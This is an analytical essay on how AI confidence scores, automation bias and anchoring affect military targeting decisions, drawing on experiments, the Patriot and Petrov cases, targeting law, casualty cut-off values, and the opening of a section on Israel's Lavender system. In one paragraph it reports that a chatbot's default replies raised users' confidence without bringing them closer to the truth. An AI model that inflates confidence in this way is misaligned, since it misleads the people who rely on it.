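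Obama could also ask Morell why he had said 60%, and Morell could tell him which evidence he doubted. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, told Bajak that she doubts any president will ever accept "the black box just told me so" as an answer. But an analyst with one minute may not have time, as a president does, to demand a better answer. Only experiments in which people take advice from software can show whether the analyst will be as cautious with the software's 0.94 as the officials were with a colleague's 65%.

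## When people follow a machine's stated confidence

Researchers who study advice from software usually ask people to answer a question, show them a machine's answer, and let them change their own. People often give up a right answer because the machine disagrees, but they also keep wrong answers when the machine is right. Few of the studies include a confidence number, so most of the evidence concerns the effect of a machine's recommendation rather than its stated confidence.

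### When following a machine is a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms of it. In errors of commission, people act on wrong advice, such as a "military" label on a clinic. In errors of omission, they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst overlooks a rocket launcher because the software drew no box around it. The experiments on lethal decisions test only errors of commission.

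People who follow a machine aren't necessarily biased. Suppose an analyst sorts 70% of buildings correctly by eye, while the software sorts 90% correctly and makes its mistakes independently. When the two disagree, the chance that the software is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

so the analyst should usually give way. If the software were right only half the time, the chance would be 30%, and the analyst should ignore it. Trust is justified when it matches the machine's record on the task, but the analyst may not know that record.

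*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines the opposite error, algorithm aversion, as discarding an algorithm's advice in favor of one's own judgment despite evidence for relying on the algorithm. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people searching photographs for a camouflaged soldier preferred their own answers to those of software that was more accurate than they were. This error can also be deadly, as it was in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew rejected its answer.

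Anchoring is a different effect, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have seen, even if it carries no information. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, though people had no reason to think the wheel's number was relevant. An analyst who distrusts the software might likewise shift their own estimate toward its 94%.

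Researchers often measure how far people move toward a recommendation with the weight of advice, (B − A) / (R − A), where A is a person's first estimate, R is the recommendation and B is the revised estimate. If the analyst starts at 40%, sees 94% and moves to 67%, the weight is 27/54, or 0.5. The measure can't distinguish trust from anchoring, since both would produce the same shift. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the mix of blue and orange in a moving display, see a machine's estimate, and revise their own. The most common strategy was to average the two, which is sensible if the person and the machine are about equally accurate. But if an analyst forwards any building above 50%, moving halfway toward the machine, from 40% to 67%, can be enough to put a building on the list.

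### Experiments on decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play a drone-warfare simulation. Players saw eight gray images for 650 milliseconds each, and each image had a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the player said from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the player answered again, and then the player decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded players that mistakes would kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but its advice was useless because it agreed or disagreed at random.

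| | In the lab (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Players' answers that changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The players had some reason to defer. They were unsure of their answers, and those who deferred had been less confident than those who did not. The online players rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Nobody told them after a round who had been right. The robot's disagreeing half the time was only weak evidence against it. If their errors were independent, a robot that was right 90% of the time would agree with a player who was right 72% of the time in about 68% of rounds. In about one 12-round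 game out of six, it would disagree six or more times. So the players' main mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task, and military staff could easily make the same assumption about software that their headquarters has bought.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Players deferred 65.1% of the time even to a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box, the version closest to a targeting screen. But Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser, so the results don't show that people defer more to machines than to other people. The researchers also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

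Horowitz and Kahn's study is much larger, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and includes human advisers. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong. The researchers described "high-confidence" advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and "low-confidence" advisers as still in testing. "Confidence" therefore referred to the description of the adviser, and participants saw no score with the advice.

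Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations, a rate that is low partly because advisers often agreed with them. The description of testing raised the rate by less than two percentage points. A well-tested human was the most persuasive adviser, but when the adviser was still in testing, people followed the AI more often than the human. People who knew little about AI changed their answers on its advice about 20% of the time, compared with about 25% for people with some knowledge and about 16% for the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate among people with some knowledge to beginners' overconfidence. However, participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, hardly better than guessing, so changing an answer wasn't usually foolish.

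Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right against the civilians' 52%, but they still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for this.

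Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the paper counts as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because the paper seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right, the AI agreed, and the cadet sensibly changed nothing. Four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each would have produced about 524 easy rounds with advice, close to the 516 the paper analyzes.

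The most realistic of these studies, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), assigned 62 US military cadets to work with a robot or a human assistant for three months. The assistant helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in a command-center simulation. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options. Saving all the civilians would kill about 6 million soldiers, and saving all the soldiers would kill 4 million civilians. The assistant first advised them to minimize total deaths, and later to minimize civilian deaths.

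After the initial advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and about half of the 30 ended with their original answers. Cadets never explicitly stated deference in more than 8% of their explanations, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." So the cadets did not follow advice blindly, and they treated robot and human advice much alike. But the study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. The dilemma also had no factual answer, unlike the question of whether a building is a clinic.

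### What a displayed number adds

None of these four experiments displayed a confidence score. To isolate a score's effect, researchers have to give two groups the same recommendation and show the score to only one of them.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made that comparison with puzzles. The AI was right on 60% of the items. On visual puzzles, people without help got 24.6% right, and groups with different kinds of AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probabilities for each option did best, but not by enough to rule out chance. On logic questions from the US law school entrance exam, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its probabilities got 47.0%. With only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The AI's answer clearly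 improved scores on the visual puzzles by a large amount, but the study found no clear sign that adding the probabilities improved them further.

Making a confidence score more accurate may barely change how closely people follow it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Calibrating the forecasts cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people's choices followed the calibrated numbers hardly any more closely than the uncalibrated ones, and their ratings of trust didn't differ significantly.

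Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the numbers using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. It holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is how it feels to the person. With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a stated 94% feels like about 84%. The researchers therefore displayed more extreme numbers to cancel the effect, and people's choices then followed the forecasts more closely. For a building with a true 94% probability of being military, the formula implies displaying nearly 99%. That might bring the analyst's sense of the probability closer to 94%, but anyone who took the display literally would think the chance of error was about 1% when it was 6%. The experiment measured how closely choices followed the forecasts, not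 whether the choices were good.

Nizri and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. In one, a model's confidence scores hardly affected people's trust, but its stated and observed accuracy did. In another, the scores helped people decide when to trust the model but didn't improve the decisions they made with it. A reasonable reading is that people use a score to decide when to follow a recommendation, but their general opinion of the machine matters more.

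### Learning to correct a biased score

People can learn to interpret a misleading confidence score if they quickly find out whether the machine was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, then an AI's judgment of which color was more common and its confidence. The colors were equally common, so participants had to judge from the score alone whether the AI was right. They learned the answer immediately after each of the 50 rounds, and the AI was right in about half of them.

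| The AI's scores | Correct judgments, first ten rounds | Correct judgments, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted up or down | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high scores usually meant a wrong answer | 42% | 69% |

Participants corrected for scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use undistorted ones. The reversed scores were much harder to use, and 44% of the people who saw them failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

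Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If c is the displayed confidence and v is the chance of being right that the person gives the AI, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its scores. At the start, people gave the AI about a 65% chance of being right when it displayed 50%. After each round they changed b by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus v. They adjusted w in a similar way. In the group whose scores were too high, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so by the end people gave a displayed 50% only about a 13% chance of being right.

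In this model, trust never changes without an outcome, because there is no prediction error. Targeting staff often have no outcome to learn from, since they may find out the truth about a building late or not at all. They are also much more likely to investigate buildings they attacked than buildings they left alone, so they would seldom discover that a low score was wrong. Even with prompt and honest reports, they would probably learn more slowly than Li and Steyvers' participants, because the scores in that experiment separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have been correct 97% of the time.

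### Explanations that raise confidence

An analyst who can't check the outcome might look at the software's explanation instead. Cohen and colleagues found that explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. In their study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three steps. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation or a map of the image regions that had influenced the AI. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the answer, and 3.81 after the explanation or map.

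On the law school questions, though, written explanations from a language model helped. People who saw them got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answers and 60% for the AI alone, but they still corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. The explanations probably helped because readers could check each step of the argument against the question. This suggests that an explanation such as "three vehicles with launch rails are parked by the north wall" could help an analyst who has time to look at the north wall, while "the pattern of activity is consistent with military use" would probably only reassure the analyst, because it doesn't identify anything specific to check.

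Talking with a chatbot may have a similar effect. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes a Princeton paper in which a popular chatbot's default replies increased users' confidence but brought them "no closer to the truth". It also reports that Wharton researchers found people relying on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Neither finding is based on military staff.

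### The Patriot shootdowns

Trained crews have killed people by acting on a machine's wrong classification. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Register (2004), citing the British accident summary, reported that the Patriot had misclassified the jet as an Iraqi missile that homes in on radar. Within weeks another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

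The British defense minister cited a failure of the system that identifies friendly aircraft, together with inexperienced troops who were "heavily reliant on technology". A Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The machine's advice also fit the crews' expectations. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the batteries were deployed on the assumption that they would face heavy missile attacks, which would leave little time for human judgment.

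Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* says the panel attributed the incidents largely to the difficulty of tracking one incoming missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft. This is another case of the base-rate problem. If 500 friendly flights passed for every enemy missile, and the system mislabeled only 0.2% of them as missiles, half of its missile warnings would be false even if it detected every missile.

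The Patriot cases show that military training doesn't reliably prevent crews from acting on a machine's error, but they are weaker evidence that automation bias caused the deaths. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that an Army research team traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had focused on ballistic missiles, so the officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft had declined. A crew that follows its training and its rules for self-defense may trust a machine too much without any personal bias. We also can't know whether the same crews would have held fire if a human had given them the wrong label.

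The shootdowns also can't show the effect of a confidence number. The error that MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes was misidentifying friendly planes as enemy missiles, not giving a misleading probability. A modest probability might have made the crews hesitate, and a high one might have removed their last doubts. The danger of misidentification remains. In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American fighter for a missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

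### Stanislav Petrov

Early on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then reported four more, and rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the bunker near Moscow that received the warnings, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed no missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

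Petrov's reasoning resembles Bayes' rule. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if the system were certain to detect a real attack, a warning would mean only about a 1% chance of war. These numbers are invented, but they show how a warning can probably be false even when the system gives it a very high reliability rating. The small number of missiles reported was further evidence against an attack.

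Petrov's case shows that an officer under great pressure can reject a machine's highest confidence rating, but not that officers usually would, since people remember him because he was unusual and right. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been completely sure the alarm was false, and put the odds at 50-50. If the missiles had been real, the same decision would have looked like a catastrophic case of algorithm aversion. Nobody can know whether he prevented a war, because his job was to report the warning, and others would have decided how to respond.

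Petrov had advantages that the analyst with one minute per building lacks. A surprise nuclear attack was implausible enough to make him look for another explanation, while an analyst in a war expects to find military buildings. He could also compare the warning with the radar and what he knew of American strategy.

### From volunteers to officers

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers who had no experience of targeting and knew that nobody would die. The results are good evidence that people who are unsure of themselves tend to defer to a machine they believe is competent, but poor evidence of how often officers would do so. Holbrook and colleagues' rates of 58% and 67% come from a memory task that made people doubt what they had just seen. An analyst who can study an image for a minute should be less easily swayed.

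The West Point results suggest that officers might do better than volunteers, at least on a task they are good at. But the cadets lacked an officer's years of experience and had no backlog of targets to get through. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's procedures could also tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which would produce the same errors even if no individual was biased.

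People may check software less carefully when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst whose system has been right 200 times in a row has little reason to check the next label carefully, even though it may be the label on the clinic. Holbrook's experiment could not detect this complacency because the robot's answers were random and nobody had a chance to see it succeed. A 12-round game would probably be too short to make people complacent anyway.

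A better test would give serving targeting officers the same recommendations with and without a confidence score, over weeks of simulated work with real targets as rare as they are in the field. Some of the scores would be badly wrong, and the officers would find out whether a recommendation was right as late and as seldom as they do in war. None of the experiments described here came close to combining these conditions, so nobody can yet reliably estimate how much a displayed score of 0.94 changes an officer's decision.

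## How sure is sure enough to kill

Nobody yet knows how much a displayed confidence of 0.94 influences an officer, but we can work out how much it should. Even if 0.94 really is the probability that the building is military, whether to strike also depends on what a correct strike would achieve, how bad a mistake would be, and whether the staff can find out more first.

### The threshold formula

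Call the probability p, the good that a correct strike does B, and the harm that a wrong one does L, with B and L measured against leaving the building alone. On average, striking does more good than harm if

pB > (1 − p)L

Solving for p gives the threshold, p*:

p* = L / (L + B)

If a wrong strike would be four times as bad as a correct one would be good, p* is 4/5, or 0.8. Other ratios give very different thresholds:

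| Harm of a wrong strike, relative to the good of a correct one | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.20 |
| Equal | 0.50 |
| 4 times | 0.80 |
| 16 times | 0.94 |
| 99 times | 0.99 |

So 0.94 is high enough unless hitting a civilian building is more than about 16 times as bad as hitting a military one is good. The commander lowered 0.94 to 0.81 because the classifier might not work in the region. That would be just high enough if hitting a civilian building were four times as bad as hitting a military one is good, but too low if it were five times as bad.

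### The value of waiting

Clearing the threshold means only that striking now is better than never striking. Often the staff can also wait and look again. Suppose L is 4B and p is 0.9. Striking now is worth 0.9B − 0.1 × 4B, or 0.5B. A perfect check would prevent every wrong strike and still allow every correct one, which is worth 0.9B. If the delay and the extra drone time reduce that by 0.1B, waiting is worth 0.8B. The commander should wait, even though 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.8.

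Real checks are imperfect. If a drone recognized a civilian building 80% of the time and never mistook a military one for civilian, the chance of a wrong strike would fall from 10% to 2%. Waiting would then be worth 0.9B − 0.02 × 4B − 0.1B, or 0.72B, which is still better than striking now.

Waiting for the perfect check also risks losing the target. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of that is below one third. This is easily true of a depot, but may not be true of a launcher that could move within the hour. A check is also useless if it can't change the decision. A second classifier trained on the same wrong labels would take up time and probably give the same answer.

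### Who decides how bad a mistake is

Engineers can estimate p by testing the software, but they cannot measure L with any test. Suppose two officers agree that a building is 94% likely to be a headquarters and might otherwise be a clinic. The first thinks destroying the clinic would be five times as bad as destroying the headquarters would be good, and the second thinks 50 times. Their thresholds are 83% and 98%, so the first would strike and the second would not.

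*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the philosopher Richard Rudner, argues that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner noted that people would want much more certainty that a drug was free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. On this argument, whoever sets a confidence threshold makes a moral choice, even if they think of it as a technical setting.

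Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A software supplier could likewise say that the program only reports 0.94 and the commander decides. That is a fairly good defense of a program that shows a probability for every building. But if the program draws boxes only around buildings that score above 0.8, somebody has already chosen a threshold, and the analyst may never notice a building that scored 0.7. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the probability is right.

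*Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021) proposes that machines list the options, the possible results and their probabilities, while commanders put a value on each result. In one example, a commander gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier without losses and sinking two but losing two jets. If she isn't, the points don't match her values.

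This exercise is useful because it makes officers face what their thresholds imply. But DeWees and colleagues would also let commanders enter the values in advance so that systems can act at machine speed. A commander might then have to choose L for a class of buildings before anyone knew whether a particular one was an empty shed or a full clinic.

### What the law requires

The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. Even when they are certain of the target, the attack must be proportionate, and only a "concrete and direct" military advantage counts in that assessment.

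Courts and military lawyers apply these rules by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The verification rule resembles the argument for waiting, since both depend on what more the attacker could find out, and the doubt rule works somewhat like a threshold.

A strike in Mosul shows how the verification rule can matter. On September 21, 2015, US-led coalition aircraft destroyed the Razzo family's homes and killed four people. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, the legal scholar Adil Haque examines the coalition's partly redacted report. Drones had filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars, and no women or children. The coalition took this as evidence of "access control" at an Islamic State site.

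Men open gates at ordinary homes too. If the footage of the gate was equally likely at a home and at a headquarters, it should not have changed the probability that the site was a headquarters. Haque found nothing in the report to suggest that more surveillance was impossible. The coalition had also spared the homes for weeks, and the report mentions no military disadvantage from this, so waiting longer would probably have done little military harm.

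States disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty. Britain and France require "substantial doubt" and add that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops. The Pentagon denied in its 2015 law of war manual that there was a legal presumption of civilian status, but adopted one in its 2023 revision, as Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar, explains in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). American commanders may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions.

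### Whether the law implies a percentage

The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) reports that the delegates who drafted it debated the doubt rule but never settled how much doubt was too much. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had to have "reasonable certainty" about a target, and a 2013 policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, but neither phrase came with a percentage.

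Schmitt and Schauss think requiring a fixed level of certainty would be a mistake, because attackers may tolerate more doubt when a target is more valuable. They compare the value of the effect an attacker wants with the value of the unintended harm, each multiplied by its probability. The wanted effect depends on identifying the target correctly, on the weapon working, and on the damage having the intended result. If the weapon and the result are certain, their formula reduces to pB > (1 − p)L, where p is the probability that the target is correctly identified, B is the value of the wanted effect, and L is the value of the unintended harm.

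Suppose an insurgent commander has an even chance of being replaced immediately, so that killing him does half as much good on average. With L at 4B, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 4/4.5, or about 0.89. Schmitt and Schauss stress that officers should use the formula to organize their thinking, not to calculate an answer.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects to this kind of balancing. If B is four times L, the threshold is only 0.2, so a soldier could deliberately kill someone who is probably a civilian. Haque argues that balancing ignores the moral difference between killing and letting die. He would require at least a reasonable belief that the target is a combatant, and more certainty when the stakes are higher. Except in rare cases, he would require conclusive reasons for a planned killing of someone who poses no immediate threat.

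Haque later described his minimum as a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. "Reliable" matters for confidence scores because a 94% score based on a ten-year-old database entry could meet the preponderance requirement but not the reliability requirement. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum but would drop the reference to belief and require only a preponderance of the evidence.

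Schmitt and Schauss are closer than their theories suggest. Both agree that nobody may attack on speculation alone. In 2016 Schmitt and two colleagues urged the Pentagon to presume civilian status wherever the preponderance of the evidence pointed to it. That presumption would rule out a confidence threshold of 0.2, however valuable the target.

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, would allow more doubt in some cases. He borrows standards from American search law and suggests requiring "probable cause" to attack objects that normally have a civilian use. In American law, probable cause can mean a chance below 50%.

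Some lawyers find the rule unworkable without a number. Arthur van Coller, in another post for Articles of War, reports Brian Cox's objection that nobody can sensibly advise an officer to presume civilian status without saying how much certainty overcomes the presumption. The complaint is fair, but any single percentage would be too strict when a missile is about to hit a city or too lax when the target is a suspected clerk. Software that flags targets still needs a threshold, so whoever configures it has to choose a number that was deliberately left open in the law.

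The philosopher Seth Lazar also rejects a fixed standard of certainty. *In Dubious Battle* (2018) argues for a form of decision theory that gives proper weight to moral duties, rather than a standard modeled on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), Lazar argued that killing an innocent person is worse the higher the probability of innocence was when the killer acted. On that view L grows as p falls, so a formula that treats L as constant can set the threshold too low.

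### When 90% of a group are fighters

The threshold formula treats all evidence alike if it leads to the same probability. A puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) suggests this may be wrong. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organizers sue one spectator, knowing nothing else about him. There is a 50.1% chance that he is a gatecrasher, and a civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely true than false. Yet most people think it would be unjust to make him pay.

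In a military version, 100 men live in a walled compound, and reliable sources say that 90 of them are fighters. A sniper sees one of the men, unarmed, crossing the yard. If the threshold is 0.8, the formula favors shooting him, because the probability that he is a fighter is 0.9. For the same reason, it favors shooting all 100 men, including the ten civilians.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that a figure about a group lacks the right causal connection to what one member did. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) focuses on whether the evidence would have been different if the accused were innocent. The sources would report 90 fighters even if the man in the yard were a civilian. Seeing him load a rocket launcher would give the sniper much better evidence, because a civilian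 probably wouldn't be doing that.

Relying on a witness who is right 90% of the time would also lead to about ten wrongful deaths in every hundred, and the harm to those victims would be the same. This is a strong objection to preferring individual evidence, so the preference needs a practical justification. One is that civilians gain little safety from staying unarmed if soldiers may kill them because of who lives nearby. Enoch and colleagues make a similar argument about incentives in court.

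The percentage also depends on which group the man is counted in. If he looks about 70, and only 10% of the men that age in the compound are fighters, the same sources put the chance that he is a fighter at 10% instead of 90%. When a decision relies on a group figure, often nobody has looked closely at the individual, so a further check may take little effort. For these reasons, the 90% figure alone should not usually be enough to justify killing him. If he ran toward a machine gun, the sniper would have less time to wait, but would also have evidence about him in particular.

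If the commander bombs the whole compound, the legal question becomes whether the expected deaths of the ten civilians are proportionate, because the 90 fighters are lawful targets. If all 100 men were fighters, a commander could lawfully strike the group even if the leader he wanted might be absent, according to Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*.

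The confidence score that software displays beside a man's name can be based mainly on his age, sex and neighborhood. Such a score describes the group of people who share those traits and is little evidence of his own conduct, whereas a score based on antennas visible on a particular roof is evidence about that building.

### Damage estimates and casualty cut-off values

Staff who are sure of a target must still estimate how many other people the strike will kill. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), they first consider the target's size, the choice of weapon, and refinements that could reduce the damage, then estimate casualties from population density tables.

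In outline, the casualty estimate is the floor area the weapon would affect, multiplied by the usual number of people per unit of area and by the share likely to be hurt. Suppose a bomb would affect 10,000 square feet of apartments, with four people per 1,000 square feet at night, and would hurt a quarter of them. The estimate is 10 × 4 × 0.25, or ten casualties. If one person per 1,000 square feet is home during the day, the estimate falls to 2.5.

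These estimates can rest on old information. The 2009 rules allowed staff to use images up to 90 days old, or 180 days if they saw no sign of change, but a displaced family can move into a building in an afternoon. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team relied on historical census figures. He also said the Pentagon never compared its predictions with actual deaths, because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015.

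A Pentagon spokesman said that producing statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduced casualties was generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, pointing to differences between predicted and actual harm. Without comparing the two, nobody can tell whether the estimates are calibrated.

Staff then compare the estimate with the casualty cut-off value to see whether the strike needs higher approval. American forces had a limit of 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although some accounts say that the United States introduced these values in 2011. Defense Daily traces numerical limits to the period after October 2001, and the term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" to 2011 or earlier. The Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful.

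Corn defends cut-off values as a way to trigger review at a higher level. They don't define how much harm is lawful, because a strike below the value could still be disproportionate if the target were trivial, and a strike above it could be lawful. Lawfare adds that commanders need rules they can apply under the stress of battle.

Critics argue that a limit on civilian deaths becomes an anchor. A commander with a limit of ten may come to see nine deaths as acceptable and stop looking for a way to cause fewer. Ratios may have a similar effect. In December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman called two civilian deaths for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive", according to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025). Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment makes anchoring plausible, but it doesn't show how strongly a numerical limit affects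 a commander.

The history of the limits partly supports the critics. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, told Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might be civilians, and Omar escaped. Gersten said commanders then wanted agreed numbers partly so that they could tell lawyers to stand down. If commanders used the numbers that way, an estimate below the limit would end a discussion that the law might still require.

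Gersten's later experience also casts doubt on the higher review, because a reviewer who always agrees doesn't add much protection. He said that when he asked General Lloyd Austin for permission to exceed a limit during the war against the Islamic State, Austin trusted his judgment "100 times out of 100", though Gersten may have asked only when he had a good case.

Cut-off values may still have saved lives. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. If so, the number does influence commanders, as the critics fear, but that is as much a reason to set it low as to abolish it. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a limit of zero prolonged the war and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. The strength of his argument depends on how many people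 the delay would endanger.

Limits on single strikes also leave the total uncapped. If the limit is five expected civilian deaths, a hundred strikes that staff expect to kill four civilians each could kill 400 without triggering a higher review. A limit can't protect people whom the estimate misses, either. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know civilians were there.

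Garlasco said that civilian harm mitigation had replaced cut-off values. This mitigation includes tracking casualties, investigating strikes and using the findings to train staff. It could supply the missing comparison between estimates and actual deaths. But Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has since cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the Pentagon may restore part of the program after American forces killed hundreds of noncombatants.

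## Machine-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both used software to recommend targets. In Gaza the software reportedly scored people, and officers used a cut-off score to decide whom to attack. In Iran a program recommended a site that had become a school, but no source shows that the program displayed a confidence score.

### How Lavender rated people

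Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. He did not publish their names, so readers can't check who they were or what they saw. Some details come from only one officer.

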